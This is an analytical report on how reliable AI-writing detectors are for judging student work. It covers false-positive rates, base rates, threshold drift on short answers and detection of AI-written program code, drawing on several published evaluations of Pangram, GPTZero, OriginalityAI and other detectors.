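| 200 (20%) | 1% | 180 | 8 | 180 of 188 (96%) |
| 200 (20%) | 5% | 180 | 40 | 180 of 220 (82%) |
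| 20 (2%) | 1% | 18 | 10 | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| 20 (2%) | 5% | 18 | 49 | 18 of 67 (27%) |

In the last row, nearly three quarters of the flagged students are innocent, although the detector clears 95% of human work. Honest students are so numerous that the 5% of them who are wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of AI users who are caught. In Schnell's own, starker example, a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. About 16% of its flags are correct if 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% are correct if half are.

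The same calculation is easier to do in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by TPR/FPR, which is 90 in the first row of the table and 18 in the second. At a base rate of 20%, the odds start at 1 to 4, so a flag raises them to 22.5 to 1 or 4.5 to 1. The FPR therefore matters more than the TPR to a buyer judging what a flag is worth. Raising the TPR from 90% to 99% strengthens a flag by only a tenth, while cutting the FPR from 5% to 1% makes it five times as strong. OpenAI's withdrawn classifier, with a published TPR of 26% and FPR of 9%, multiplied the odds by less than 3. At a base rate of 20%, 58% of its flags would have been wrong.

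The TPR matters more for the submissions that the detector doesn't flag. In the first row of the table, 812 submissions get no flag, and 20 of those are AI-written. An unflagged submission is therefore probably human-written, but the detector misses one in ten of the AI-written ones.

Teachers rarely know the base rate, but flags can give a rough idea of it if the FPR is known and low. In 2025, GPTZero labelled 29.4% of the essays in the admissions data as AI with high confidence, although the programme explicitly forbade AI use. If its FPR was still no higher than the 0.3% of 2022, at most about 1% of these labels would be false. AI writing was common in this group, and most flags were probably right. The same tool's flags would be much less reliable on essays that students wrote by hand in a supervised room, where the base rate is close to zero.

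A teacher may also have reasons to suspect a particular student, which raises the starting odds. But if the teacher is suspicious because of how the essay reads, the detector may be responding to the same features, and multiplying the odds by 90 would then count the same evidence twice.

Even a low FPR produces many false flags at the scale of a university. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) describes a memo from Washington State University, which checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. The university estimated that, at an FPR of 1%, almost 1,500 assignments were probably falsely flagged. This estimate is slightly too high because it applies the 1% to every assignment, including any that were AI-written. Calculating what share of all flags were false would also require the total number of flags.

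### One student, 40 submissions

A student may submit 40 pieces of work over a degree. If the detector has an FPR of 1% and its errors are independent, an honest student has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of never being flagged, and so a 33% chance of at least one false flag. The chance of at least one false flag is 4% at an FPR of 0.1% and 87% at an FPR of 5%.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same person writes all 40 pieces. Someone whose plain, regular prose triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again, a tendency that Garland's personal FPR describes. Suppose 90% of students have an FPR of 0.1% and the other 10% have one of 9.1%, which gives the same 1% average. Over 40 submissions, about 4% of the first group and 98% of the second would get at least one false flag. That is 13% of all students instead of 33%, but students in the second group would average between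 three and four false flags each.

This affects how to read a second flag. If errors were independent and the FPR were 1%, one honest student in 10,000 would be falsely flagged on both of two essays. In the example just given, about eight in 10,000 would be, nearly all of them from the unlucky tenth. A disciplinary panel that treats each new flag as independent evidence will be too confident that these students used AI.

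### Measured error rates on full-length text

Jabarian and Imas provide one of the fullest independent comparisons. Their 1,992 human passages all date from before 2020 and include no student essays: 1,000 are novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a matching set of similar length. The researchers ran all the passages through the 2025 versions of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, and through an open RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output.

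With the threshold at 0.5 on each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Depending on which model wrote the AI passages, Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of them and GPTZero missed 0.3% to 2.9%. OriginalityAI missed 2.7% of the Gemini passages but 37% of those from Claude Opus 4. RoBERTa missed very few AI passages, but only because it flagged almost everything, including 95% of the human passages.

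For the comparison by length, the researchers set each detector's threshold to maximise TPR − FPR in each genre. In the table, "missed" is the share of AI passages that the detector did not flag. The ranges cover the different genres and, for misses, also the four models.

| Text | Pangram FPR | Pangram missed | GPTZero FPR | GPTZero missed | OriginalityAI FPR | OriginalityAI missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
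| Novels and résumés, about 790–970 words | 0% | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0–3.2% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.6% |
| News and blogs, about 200–460 words | 0–0.1% | 0–1.0% | 0.5–1.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–0.3% | 0–2.1% |
| Reviews, about 80–130 words | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2.0% | 1.0–2.4% | 0.5–7.0% | 1.7–2.2% | 0–4.5% |

These figures overstate the accuracy of all three products, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same texts they used to measure the errors. A teacher could not easily reproduce the results, because the best threshold varied with the type of text. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. OriginalityAI gained most from the fitting. It missed only 0.2% of the Claude Opus 4 novels once the threshold for novels fell to 0.003, which means it scored them higher than the human novels but still gave many of them low scores.

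The researchers also looked separately at passages under 50 words, about 160 human ones and as many from each model. They left out OriginalityAI, which rejected some of these passages as too short. Pangram's FPR reached 2.5% in one genre and GPTZero's 3.3%. GPTZero missed up to 20% of the AI reviews and blog posts, and Pangram up to 6.7%. The worst results were for news, where GPTZero missed 44% of the passages from Claude Opus 4 and Pangram missed 22%. But every news rate is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests there were only nine news passages per model. Some of the AI passages were also unrealistic. The paper reprints one that is a refusal to write a joke, which no student would hand in.

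In another test, the researchers put every AI passage through StealthGPT, a humaniser (a program that rewrites AI text so that detectors take it for human writing). Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any genre, while OriginalityAI missed between 2% and 21% and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. The test used only one humaniser at its default setting, but it shows that tools with similar error rates on unaltered AI text can have very different error rates on disguised text.

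Epoch AI, a research group, tested newer versions of the same three products in June 2026. It used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT was released. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. OriginalityAI flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. When Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", each detector missed at most 1% of the texts.

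The group then showed the models five real passages by an author and asked for a new one in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and OriginalityAI 18%. For scientific writing, the three detectors missed between 24% and 29%, and Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations. A student could do the same with five old essays. Such imitation mainly makes the absence of a flag less informative. A flag is still strong evidence, because with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 1% it multiplies the odds that the text is AI-written by 75.

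*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero, on 200 human texts from a standard test collection and on texts from recent models. But a detector with a true FPR of 1.5% would produce no false flags on 200 human texts about one time in 20. For Epoch AI's 495 passages, the FPR that gives the same chance is 0.6%, or higher if errors cluster by author, since each author supplied five passages. A school can't tell from a result of zero whether to expect 0 or 50 false flags a year.

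People have already reported false flags from the tool with the best results. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer writes that Pangram labelled a section of one of his old posts 100% AI with high confidence, though no language model had written or edited any of it. Nobody else can confirm this, as deBoer recognises. Even if he is right, a single case is compatible with a very low FPR, because people check a great many texts and those who are wrongly flagged have good reason to write about it.

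### Choosing the false-positive rate first

Before choosing a detector, a school can decide how many false flags it will tolerate. Jabarian and Imas call this limit a policy cap. They calibrated each detector to several caps and compared how much AI writing it caught at each one.

| Cap on the FPR | Pangram missed | GPTZero missed | OriginalityAI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.4–14% |
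| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 100% | 0.8–23% |

GPTZero missed 100% of AI passages at the 0.5% cap because of how its scores were distributed. Its FPR was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because about 14 of the human passages had very high scores. No threshold could exclude those 14 and still flag any AI text. A few passages therefore made the difference between a tool that was excellent at a 1% cap and one that was useless at 0.5%. RoBERTa missed over 99% of AI passages at either cap.

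The cap on the FPR should depend on the base rate. For 95% of flags to be right with a TPR of 90%, the FPR can be at most about 1.2% if a fifth of submissions are AI-written, but only about 0.1% if one in 50 is. Checking that a detector stays below 0.1% takes a lot of human writing. Even 3,000 known human essays with no flags would only just support that claim. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their collection was too small to really test it, since one false flag among 1,992 passages is already an FPR of 0.05%.

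Garland recommends collecting confirmed human work and measuring the false positive rate separately for each kind of task, because a 500-word summary of a set article leaves less room for individual style than a personal reflection. Essays written before ChatGPT are an obvious source. However, a teacher who sees only a label or a rounded percentage can't cap this rate, because doing so requires the underlying scores.

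### When "mixed" counts as AI use

The admissions study shows what happens when an institution broadens its definition of a flag. Isley and colleagues analysed 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025, each with about five essays of 250 to 500 words. They treated all essays from 2020 to 2022 as human-written. The 2022 deadline was 1 December, one day after ChatGPT's release, so few applicants could have used it. Both detectors, GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1, have a "Mixed" label. The table gives the share of essays that each detector wrongly flagged and, in brackets, the share of applicants with at least one such essay.

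| Year | GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | GPTZero, "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | Pangram, "AI" | Pangram, "AI" or "Mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.1% (0.7%) | 1.4% (6.4%) | 0.0% (0.2%) | 1.4% (6.3%) |
| 2021 | 0.1% (0.5%) | 1.0% (4.7%) | 0.1% (0.4%) | 1.6% (7.2%) |
| 2022 | 0.3% (1.4%) | 1.6% (6.8%) | 0.1% (0.5%) | 2.8% (11.9%) |

Counting "Mixed" results as AI use multiplied Pangram's false flags in 2022 by more than 20, enough to flag an essay from nearly one applicant in eight. At a base rate of 20% and a TPR of 90%, the rise in FPR from 0.1% to 2.8% would increase the share of wrong flags from under 1% to 11%. The broader rule would also catch more AI use, but the study can't show how much more because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. The low FPR of the "AI" label doesn't apply to an institution that also investigates "Mixed" results.

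These data can also be used to check whether a detector's errors on one person's essays are independent. If they were, GPTZero's 2020 false-flag rate of 1.4% per essay would mean that 6.8% of applicants had at least one of their five essays falsely flagged. The actual figure was 6.4%. For Pangram in 2022, the prediction is 13.2% and the actual figure 11.9%. With the broad definition, the observed share is slightly below the prediction for both detectors in all three years, as it would be if errors clustered a little. This may not hold for three years of coursework in one subject, which is not much like five short essays on different questions.

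File preparation also affects the result. Before their final analysis, Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks from the documents. This changed the detector's label on 1,015 essays (2.7% of the total), 865 of which went from AI to another label.

### Why published accuracy figures disagree

The most quoted independent test, by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, is also one of the oldest. It dates from spring 2023 and, according to Garland's summary, found that none of 14 tools reached 80% accuracy. Other results from those months were worse. In one small test that Weber-Wulff and colleagues review, seven tools recognised 28% of AI passages on average, and in a much larger one the best online tool recognised fewer than half. At the time, four companies each claimed to have the best detector on the market. All of those tools were being used to recognise text from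 the ChatGPT of early 2023.

Newer tests can include old detectors. On news written by Claude Sonnet 4, the RoBERTa classifier that Jabarian and Imas tested had an AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. An average "accuracy of AI detectors" that combines such a tool with current commercial ones won't accurately describe any of them.

Even results for a single product vary. OriginalityAI's FPR was 0.1% in Jabarian and Imas's test at a threshold of 0.5 and 4% in Epoch AI's. The tests used different versions and different texts, so it's impossible to tell which caused the gap. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors by accuracy at a fixed threshold. Pangram scored 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and OriginalityAI 0.897. OriginalityAI was more likely than the others to label a text as AI, whether a person or an AI had written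 it. GPTZero had a perfect score in *Synthetic Sources?*, published in the same month, but that study used different texts.

The threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. OriginalityAI missed over a third of Claude Opus 4's texts at one threshold Jabarian and Imas used, and no more than about 4% in any genre at another. Researchers make a similar choice when they decide which of a detector's labels count as a flag. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* counted Pangram 2's "Possibly AI" and "Likely AI" labels as mixed. Another researcher might have counted "Likely AI" as a flag and reported a higher TPR and FPR for the same output.

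Some published flag rates can be mistaken for false-positive rates. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* ran Pangram and GPTZero on the original abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any from 2013 to 2015. Among those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Many academics now use AI to write or polish their abstracts, so an unknown number of those flags are correct, and the later figures don't show how often detectors wrongly accuse researchers.

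## Judging a short answer

A short answer gives a detector few tokens to average, so a single unusual word can decide the score. Correct answers to a narrow question also tend to be alike, whoever writes them. Asking for longer answers gives the detector more tokens, but it doesn't make a factual answer more distinctive.

A student and a chatbot might both answer the question of why ice floats with "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water". Suppose that 20% of students' answers and 30% of chatbots' answers are exactly that sentence. Seeing it would then multiply the odds of AI use by only 1.5. If chatbots wrote 20% of all the answers submitted, the chance that a chatbot wrote this one would rise from 20% to 27%, and no detector could do better from the text alone. Answers of the same length would vary far more if students were asked what surprised them most during the ice experiment.

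*Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) shows how much detection can depend on the question students were asked. The researchers asked a language model to rate how likely it was that AI had written each response. On a reflection question, plain AI responses averaged 87.0 and real students' responses averaged 68.8. The reported effect size corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92, which fell to about 0.57 when the generating model added typing errors. On a short-answer question, real students' answers averaged 74.1, higher than any group of AI answers. AI answers containing words such as "becoz" and "u" often got low ratings. The study used one question of each kind and a prompted language model, so it doesn't show how often a commercial detector would make the same mistake.

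### How a threshold drifts as texts get shorter

A threshold that is safe for essays can be unsafe for short answers. Janga and Zhan derive the size of this drift for detectors whose score is an average over tokens. Suppose that human texts of n tokens have an average score of μ₀, and that their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of

σ₀ / √(ρn).

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation for a single token. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, allows for dependence between neighbouring tokens. With a ρ of 0.5, for example, 200 tokens carry as much information as 100 independent ones.

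To get a chosen FPR at n₀ tokens, the tester sets the threshold at

τ = μ₀ + z × σ₀ / √(ρn₀),

where z is how many standard deviations above the mean the threshold must lie. For an FPR of 1%, z is 2.326. If the tester then uses the same threshold on texts of n tokens, it lies (τ − μ₀) / (σ₀ / √(ρn)) standard deviations above the mean, which simplifies to z√(n/n₀). Therefore

FPR at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀)),

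where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. Both σ₀ and ρ have cancelled out.

If a detector's threshold gives a 1% false positive rate (FPR) at 200 tokens, the FPR is higher for shorter texts because their scores are more spread out, so more human-written ones cross the same threshold. At 100 tokens, the threshold is only 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and the FPR is 5%. At 50 tokens, or about 40 words, it is 1.163 standard deviations above, and the FPR is 12.2%, or about one answer in eight. At 10 tokens, the FPR reaches 30%.

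All this assumes that human texts have the same average score at every length. If the average changes, the bracket in the formula gains a second term:

√(ρn) × (μ₀(n₀) − μ₀(n)) / σ₀.

When short human texts score lower on average, this term is positive and can push the FPR below its target. This happens with log-likelihood, the average log probability per token. In Janga and Zhan's data, the average for human texts fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 32 to 240. The likely reason is that a model has little context for predicting the opening words of a passage. Short texts are therefore less predictable on average, which makes this detector more likely to classify them as human.

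### How much text a detector needs

Keeping the FPR down is easy if the detector may miss most AI text. Janga and Zhan therefore also work out how many tokens a detector needs to reach a chosen TPR at a chosen FPR:

n* = (1/ρ) × ((z × σ₀ + z′ × σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))².

The new terms are μ₁ and σ₁, the mean and standard deviation of the per-token score in AI text, and z′, which depends on the TPR and is 0.842 for a TPR of 80%. A stricter FPR, a higher TPR or a wider spread of scores increases the numerator. The denominator is the gap between the average scores of AI and human tokens. Even a small ρ increases the required length because related tokens repeat some of the same evidence.

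In Janga and Zhan's simulation, both standard deviations are 1, the gap is 0.25 and ρ is 0.54. With these values, reaching a TPR of 80% takes 298 tokens (about 230 words) at an FPR of 1%, or 184 tokens at an FPR of 5%. Halving the gap quadruples the 298 tokens to nearly 1,200. A detector that barely separates human from AI tokens therefore needs far more text than any short answer provides, wherever the teacher sets the threshold.

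Janga and Zhan also applied the formula to log-likelihood scores from real passages. Using the averages and spreads measured at 200 tokens, they estimate that a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 5% would require about 1,100 tokens, or 850 words. The 10-token measurements give about 6,000 tokens, because the gap between the human and AI averages was smaller at that length (0.13, compared with 0.46 at 200 tokens). The formula assumes the same gap at every length, so the 1,100-token estimate is a rough guide. Janga and Zhan tested no passages longer than 200 tokens.

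### Tests on passages of 10 to 200 tokens

Janga and Zhan cut their Wikipedia, news and review passages, and AI passages on the same topics, to the first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens and aimed for an FPR of 5%. The table's FPR columns show how often the detectors wrongly flag human text when a threshold set at 200 tokens is applied to shorter texts. The TPR columns show how much AI text the detectors catch when each length has its own threshold.

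| Tokens | Binoculars FPR, 200-token threshold | Log-likelihood FPR, 200-token threshold | Binoculars TPR, separate thresholds | Log-likelihood TPR, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 21.9% | 2.0% | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

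The average Binoculars score for human text was the same at every length, so the simple drift formula applies. It predicts a false positive rate of 36% at 10 tokens, not far above the 29.4% that Janga and Zhan measured. With the long-text threshold, log-likelihood flagged only 1% of the human texts at that length, but it can't have caught more than 3.7% of the AI texts, because that is how many it caught with a looser threshold made for 10 tokens.

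Part of the change between 100 and 200 tokens may come from the mix of texts. Few of the news stories reached 200 tokens, so news made up a third of the shorter human passages but only 2.5% of the 200-token ones. Length still mattered within each kind of text. Between 50 and 200 tokens, the Binoculars TPR rose from 41% to 85% on reviews and from 11% to 34% on Wikipedia passages. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) partly conflicts with these results, as it found Binoculars stable down to 50 words. In the same study, another detector, RADAR, flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts.

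None of these passages is a student's answer. A passage cut off after 10 tokens usually stops mid-sentence, while a 10-token answer is complete. The passages also cover thousands of topics, so the tests measure how detectors perform with few tokens, but hardly measure how they perform when everyone gives the same correct answer. Detectors could well do worse on a class's answers to one factual question.

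Classifiers trained on labelled examples can do better on short text than these zero-shot detectors. For instance, Pangram made few errors on most kinds of passage under 50 words. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that its own detectors for scientific writing caught more than 80% of AI-written proofs and 88% of AI-written prose under 100 words at an FPR of 0.1%, while Pangram 4's detection rate depended much more on length. But the detectors used the same thresholds at every length, so the FPR for short passages alone may not have been 0.1%.

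### Training a detector on the course's own questions

*Detecting LLM-Generated Short Answers and Effects on Learner Performance* (2025) is one of two studies that tested detectors on answers from actual courses. It used 333 responses from a lesson on motivational strategies. GPTZero classified 70% of them correctly, a simple classifier based on style 77%, and a language model fine-tuned for the task 80%. GPTZero also classified 86 responses as AI when the correct label was "Uncertain", compared with 28 for the fine-tuned model. That label suggests the researchers did not know where every answer came from, which makes the accuracy figures less reliable.

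*Beyond Response Scoring* (2026) reports much better results for a detector trained on short mathematics answers. The detector was 95.9% accurate on 1,004 test responses based on the semesters from spring 2018 to spring 2022. It caught 96.4% of the AI answers, and 95.5% of the answers it flagged were AI-written. These figures imply that about half of the test answers were AI-written and that the FPR was about 4.6%. A detector trained this way can learn how students usually answer the course's questions, which a general product cannot.

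The researchers then ran the detector on 13,874 responses from autumn 2022 to autumn 2024 and flagged 2,896 of them, or 21%. If the error rates stayed the same, about 500 of those flags, nearly a fifth, would be false. The rates may have been worse, because both students and chatbots changed over those two years. They used the scores to give possibly AI-assisted answers less weight when estimating students' skills. A false flag does less harm there than in a misconduct case. Few teachers have several years of old answers to the same questions, so few could train such a detector.

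### A separate threshold for each length

To stop a threshold from drifting, a school can set one for each length. Janga and Zhan do this by ranking. To judge a 50-token answer, the detector scores it alongside, say, 199 human texts of the same length and flags the answer only if it ranks among the top 10 of the 200. If the student wrote the answer, and it is the same kind of writing as the other 199, its chance of ranking that high is 5%. In general,

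p = (1 + number of human texts that score at least as high) / (m + 1),

where m is the number of human texts, and the detector flags the answer if p is no greater than the chosen FPR.

Setting a separate threshold for each text length worked on average. Over 300 random divisions of the data, the mean false positive rate was between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector at every length, though the rate in any single division could be off by about 1.7 percentage points. Using one threshold for all texts from 10 to 100 tokens did not work. Binoculars then flagged 10.6% of the 10-token human-written texts and 1.4% of the 100-token ones.

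The method needs a lot of known human writing. Setting a threshold for an FPR of 1% takes at least 99 human texts at each length, and even 100 is too few to control the rate closely. In Janga and Zhan's simulation, the real FPR with 100 texts ranged from 0.02% to 3.7% in 95% of trials. With 1,000 texts, the range was 0.5% to 1.8%. The texts also have to resemble the work being judged. At 50 tokens, a log-likelihood threshold that flagged 5% of the mixed human passages flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages. A threshold based on essay openings could therefore be badly wrong for chemistry answers of the same length.

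A flag on a short text is weak evidence of AI use, even with a well-set threshold. At 10 tokens, Binoculars has a TPR of 10.5% and an FPR of 5%, so a flag only doubles the odds that the answer is AI-written. If a fifth of the answers are AI-written, about two thirds of the flags will be wrong. A log-likelihood flag at that length is slightly more likely on a human text than on an AI one, so it should make a teacher slightly less suspicious.

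### Matching lengths in the training data

A trained classifier can also learn to treat shortness as a sign of AI. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, fine-tuned a multilingual language model to detect AI text in Kazakh, using human passages published before ChatGPT. At its default threshold, the detector flagged 7.6% of the human test passages at full length, but 24.4% after Ozaman cut them to their first 50 words. Ozaman attributes this partly to the training data, because 18.5% of the AI texts had under 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones. Adding training texts from two Kazakh-built models, one of which usually produced short texts, raised the share of human 50-word excerpts flagged to 82.2%.

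Ozaman then cut half of the human training passages to lengths typical of the AI texts, and 15% of both the human and AI texts to between 40 and 120 words. At the default threshold, this lowered the FPR on 50-word excerpts from 26.9% to 13.2%. (The 26.9% is higher than the earlier 24.4% because Ozaman had by then also trained the detector on text in Kazakhstan's new Latin alphabet.) A threshold calibrated on full-length human passages lowered the FPR to 3.6%, and a separate threshold for short texts lowered it to 1.3%. The short-text threshold also reduced the share of 50-word AI excerpts that the detector caught from 94.2% to 67.3%.

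Most of the improvement came from the thresholds. With separate thresholds but no length matching, the FPR on 50-word excerpts was 1.5% and the TPR was 79.4%. Ozaman's original detector did about as well on short texts as the length-matched one with separate thresholds. With only a threshold calibrated on full-length passages, it had an FPR of 1.0% and a TPR of 67.5%. The study therefore gives clear evidence that a mismatch in length can cause false flags, but weaker evidence that matched training is the best fix. The excerpts came from web pages, and the thresholds were based on only 391 human passages, which leaves a range of 0.3% to 3.6% around the final FPR of 1.3%.

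### Refusing to give a verdict

Janga and Zhan add a rule for lengths at which a detector misses too much AI text. They measure its TPR on known AI texts of each length. If the upper end of the confidence interval is below a chosen floor, the detector returns "insufficient evidence at this length". This decision depends only on length, not on the detector's score for the student's answer, so it doesn't change the FPR of the remaining verdicts.

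With a floor of 80%, none of the three detectors would give a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens. With a floor of 50%, only Binoculars would, and only at 200 tokens. A teacher who sets 30-word questions would therefore learn nothing from the detector, but would also avoid the mistake of treating an unflagged answer as cleared when the detector misses nine AI answers in ten.

Commercial products apply a cruder version of this rule, a minimum length:

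- Turnitin requires at least 300 words of long-form prose in English, according to Turnitin's *Why can't I see the AI writing detection report?*. Below that it produces no report. Turnitin also leaves out lists, headings, references, tables, formulas and code, so a 400-word worksheet may not qualify.
- Pangram 3.1 needs 75 words, according to Emi and colleagues. For version 4, eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* puts the limit at 50 words.
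- GPTZero's minimum is 250 characters, or roughly 40 words, according to MSPoweruser's *GPTZero Review*, and Weber-Wulff and colleagues recorded the same figure in 2023. A help page that GPTZero updated in October 2026 gives no minimum. It says only that accuracy rises with length and is lowest for single sentences.
- OriginalityAI's help page *Minimum Word Counts For Scans* gives a minimum of 100 words on the website and none for programs that use the detector directly. The same 60-word answer could therefore be refused in one place and scored in the other.

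In *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?*, Pangram engineer Masrour (2025) explains the limit using the word "delve". The word was nearly 15 times as common in AI writing as in human writing in the company's data, but anyone might write "opportunity to delve into this", so the detector needs the surrounding sentences to tell AI writing from human writing.

A text just over the minimum length is not much easier to judge than one just under it. In Janga and Zhan's tests, the true positive rate rose gradually with length. Turnitin warns that its results for documents of a few hundred words are mostly "all or nothing", because the detector scores the text as a single segment. It could therefore label a 320-word answer entirely AI-generated even if a chatbot wrote only part of it.

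### Pooling a student's answers

A teacher with 10 short answers from the same student might hope to judge them together. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the theoretical case for doing so. They show that the number of texts an ideal detector needs grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1 / (1 − A)),

where δ is the total variation distance between human and AI texts and A is the AUROC to be reached. With a δ of 0.1, even the best detector has an AUROC of only about 0.6 on a single text, but enough texts can bring it as close to 1 as anyone likes. Halving δ quadruples the number of texts needed. If δ is zero, because everyone words the answer the same way, no number is enough.

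In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 on single passages to 0.97 on pairs. Combining independent evidence probably explains only part of this gain. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, averaging two independent scores would raise the AUROC from 0.73 to about 0.81. The classifier for pairs was trained separately, which may explain some of the rest.

Many short answers also provide weaker evidence than one long answer with the same number of tokens. If Janga and Zhan's log-likelihood figures for 10-token passages held for each answer, and the answers were independent, averaging across 20 answers (200 tokens) would catch only about 7% of AI users at an FPR of 5%. A continuous 200-token passage gave a TPR of 36%. Each new answer starts without the context that helps the model distinguish human from AI wording.

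The theorem also assumes that the texts are independent draws from one of two known sources, human or AI. Chakraborty and colleagues extend it to related texts, such as several sentences on one topic, and find that the detector then needs more texts. Neither version covers a student whose writing differs from the human average because, as Garland points out, the proof takes the human distribution as known.

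Suppose that AI answers score 1 on average and a typical student's answers score 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. At a false positive rate of 5% for typical students, a detector catches 26% of AI users from one answer and 99% from the average of 16. If an honest student's plain style gives an average score of 0.6, the detector flags that student 15% of the time from one answer and 77% of the time from the average of 16. Averaging reduces the chance variation between answers but not the effect of the student's style, so the detector wrongly flags this student more often.

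Pooling answers can also hide AI use. If a student uses a chatbot for four of the 16 answers and writes the rest like a typical student, the average score is 0.25 and the detector flags the set only 26% of the time.

A school that wants to pool answers can allow for some of this by calibrating on sets of 16 answers that known students wrote. The standard deviation of the pooled scores is then

√(s² + σ²/k),

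where s is the standard deviation between students' averages, σ the standard deviation among one student's answers and k the number of answers. More answers shrink only the second term. The threshold has to rise to allow for s, so the detector catches fewer AI users than the 99% in the example. The 5% would then hold for honest students on average, but the student with the plain style would still face a higher risk than the others.

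## Judging program code

A program usually contains more tokens than a short answer, but the rules of the programming language, the wording of the exercise and the teacher's starter code leave its author few free choices. Detectors made for prose have done little better than guessing on code, and Turnitin leaves code out of its score. Detectors trained on code do much better, but mainly when a model wrote the whole file.

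### Free choices in a ten-line function

Suppose an exercise asks for a Python function that averages the positive numbers in a list and returns 0 if there are none. The teacher supplies the first line. The table shows a typical solution and what a student could have written differently without changing the approach.

| Line | Code | Free choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def mean_positive(numbers):` | None, because it is starter code |
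| 2 | `total = 0` | The name `total` |
| 3 | `count = 0` | The name `count` |
| 4 | `for n in numbers:` | The name `n` |
| 5 | `if n > 0:` | Almost none |
| 6 | `total = total + n` | `=`, because `total += n` does the same |
| 7 | `count = count + 1` | `=`, for the same reason |
| 8 | `if count == 0:` | `==`, because the student could test for `count > 0` and swap the two results |
| 9 | `return 0` | None |
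| 10 | `return total / count` | None |

Counting each name, number, operator and punctuation mark as one token, the function has 43 tokens. Only about six are free choices: three names, the equals signs in lines 6 and 7, and the comparison in line 8. Once the student chooses the name `total`, its three later appearances are fixed. A student could take a different approach, such as first making a list of the positive numbers, but beginners who have just learned loops are likely to write something close to this function.

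Even where the author is free to choose, some options are more common than others. Suppose that for each of the six free choices, 60% of students and 80% of models pick the most common option, and that the choices are independent. Each common option then multiplies the odds of AI use by 1.33, and all six together by 5.6. If a fifth of submissions are AI-written, the chance that a model wrote a submission with all six common options is 58%. The real evidence would be weaker, because a student who writes `total = total + n` will almost always write `count = count + 1` as well. A detector that averages over all 43 tokens also dilutes the six informative ones with 37 that provide almost no evidence about the author.

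Ye, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code*, used entropy, a model's average uncertainty about the next token, to measure how common such forced tokens are. Over 70% of code tokens had an entropy below 1, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two or three equally likely tokens. Entropy varied much more in prose. The AUROC of GLTR and DetectGPT fell by around 32% on code.

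Many programmers also use a formatter, a program that resets spacing and line breaks to a standard layout. Formatting removes any sign of the author from the layout but keeps the names and comments.

### Early tests on code

In *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code*, Pan, Shin and colleagues (2024) collected 5,069 Python problems with human solutions, mostly from the websites Kaggle and LeetCode. They asked ChatGPT to solve the same problems and ran both sets of programs through five general detectors. The table gives the results for ChatGPT's unmodified answers.

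| Detector | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2 Detector | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| GLTR | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 72.4% |
| Sapling | 73.3% | 52.2% |

Four of the five detectors flagged human and AI programs at almost the same rate, so their flags did not help tell the two apart. Sapling's flags helped slightly, but it flagged more than half of the human programs. (Pan and colleagues treat human code as the positive class, so their published "true positive rate" of 99% for GPTZero is the share of human programs that it did not flag.) Accuracy also depended on the prompt given to ChatGPT. GLTR's accuracy rose from 50% to 77% when the researchers asked for a standard kind of test code along with the solution, and was 48% when they added "Please mimic a human response."

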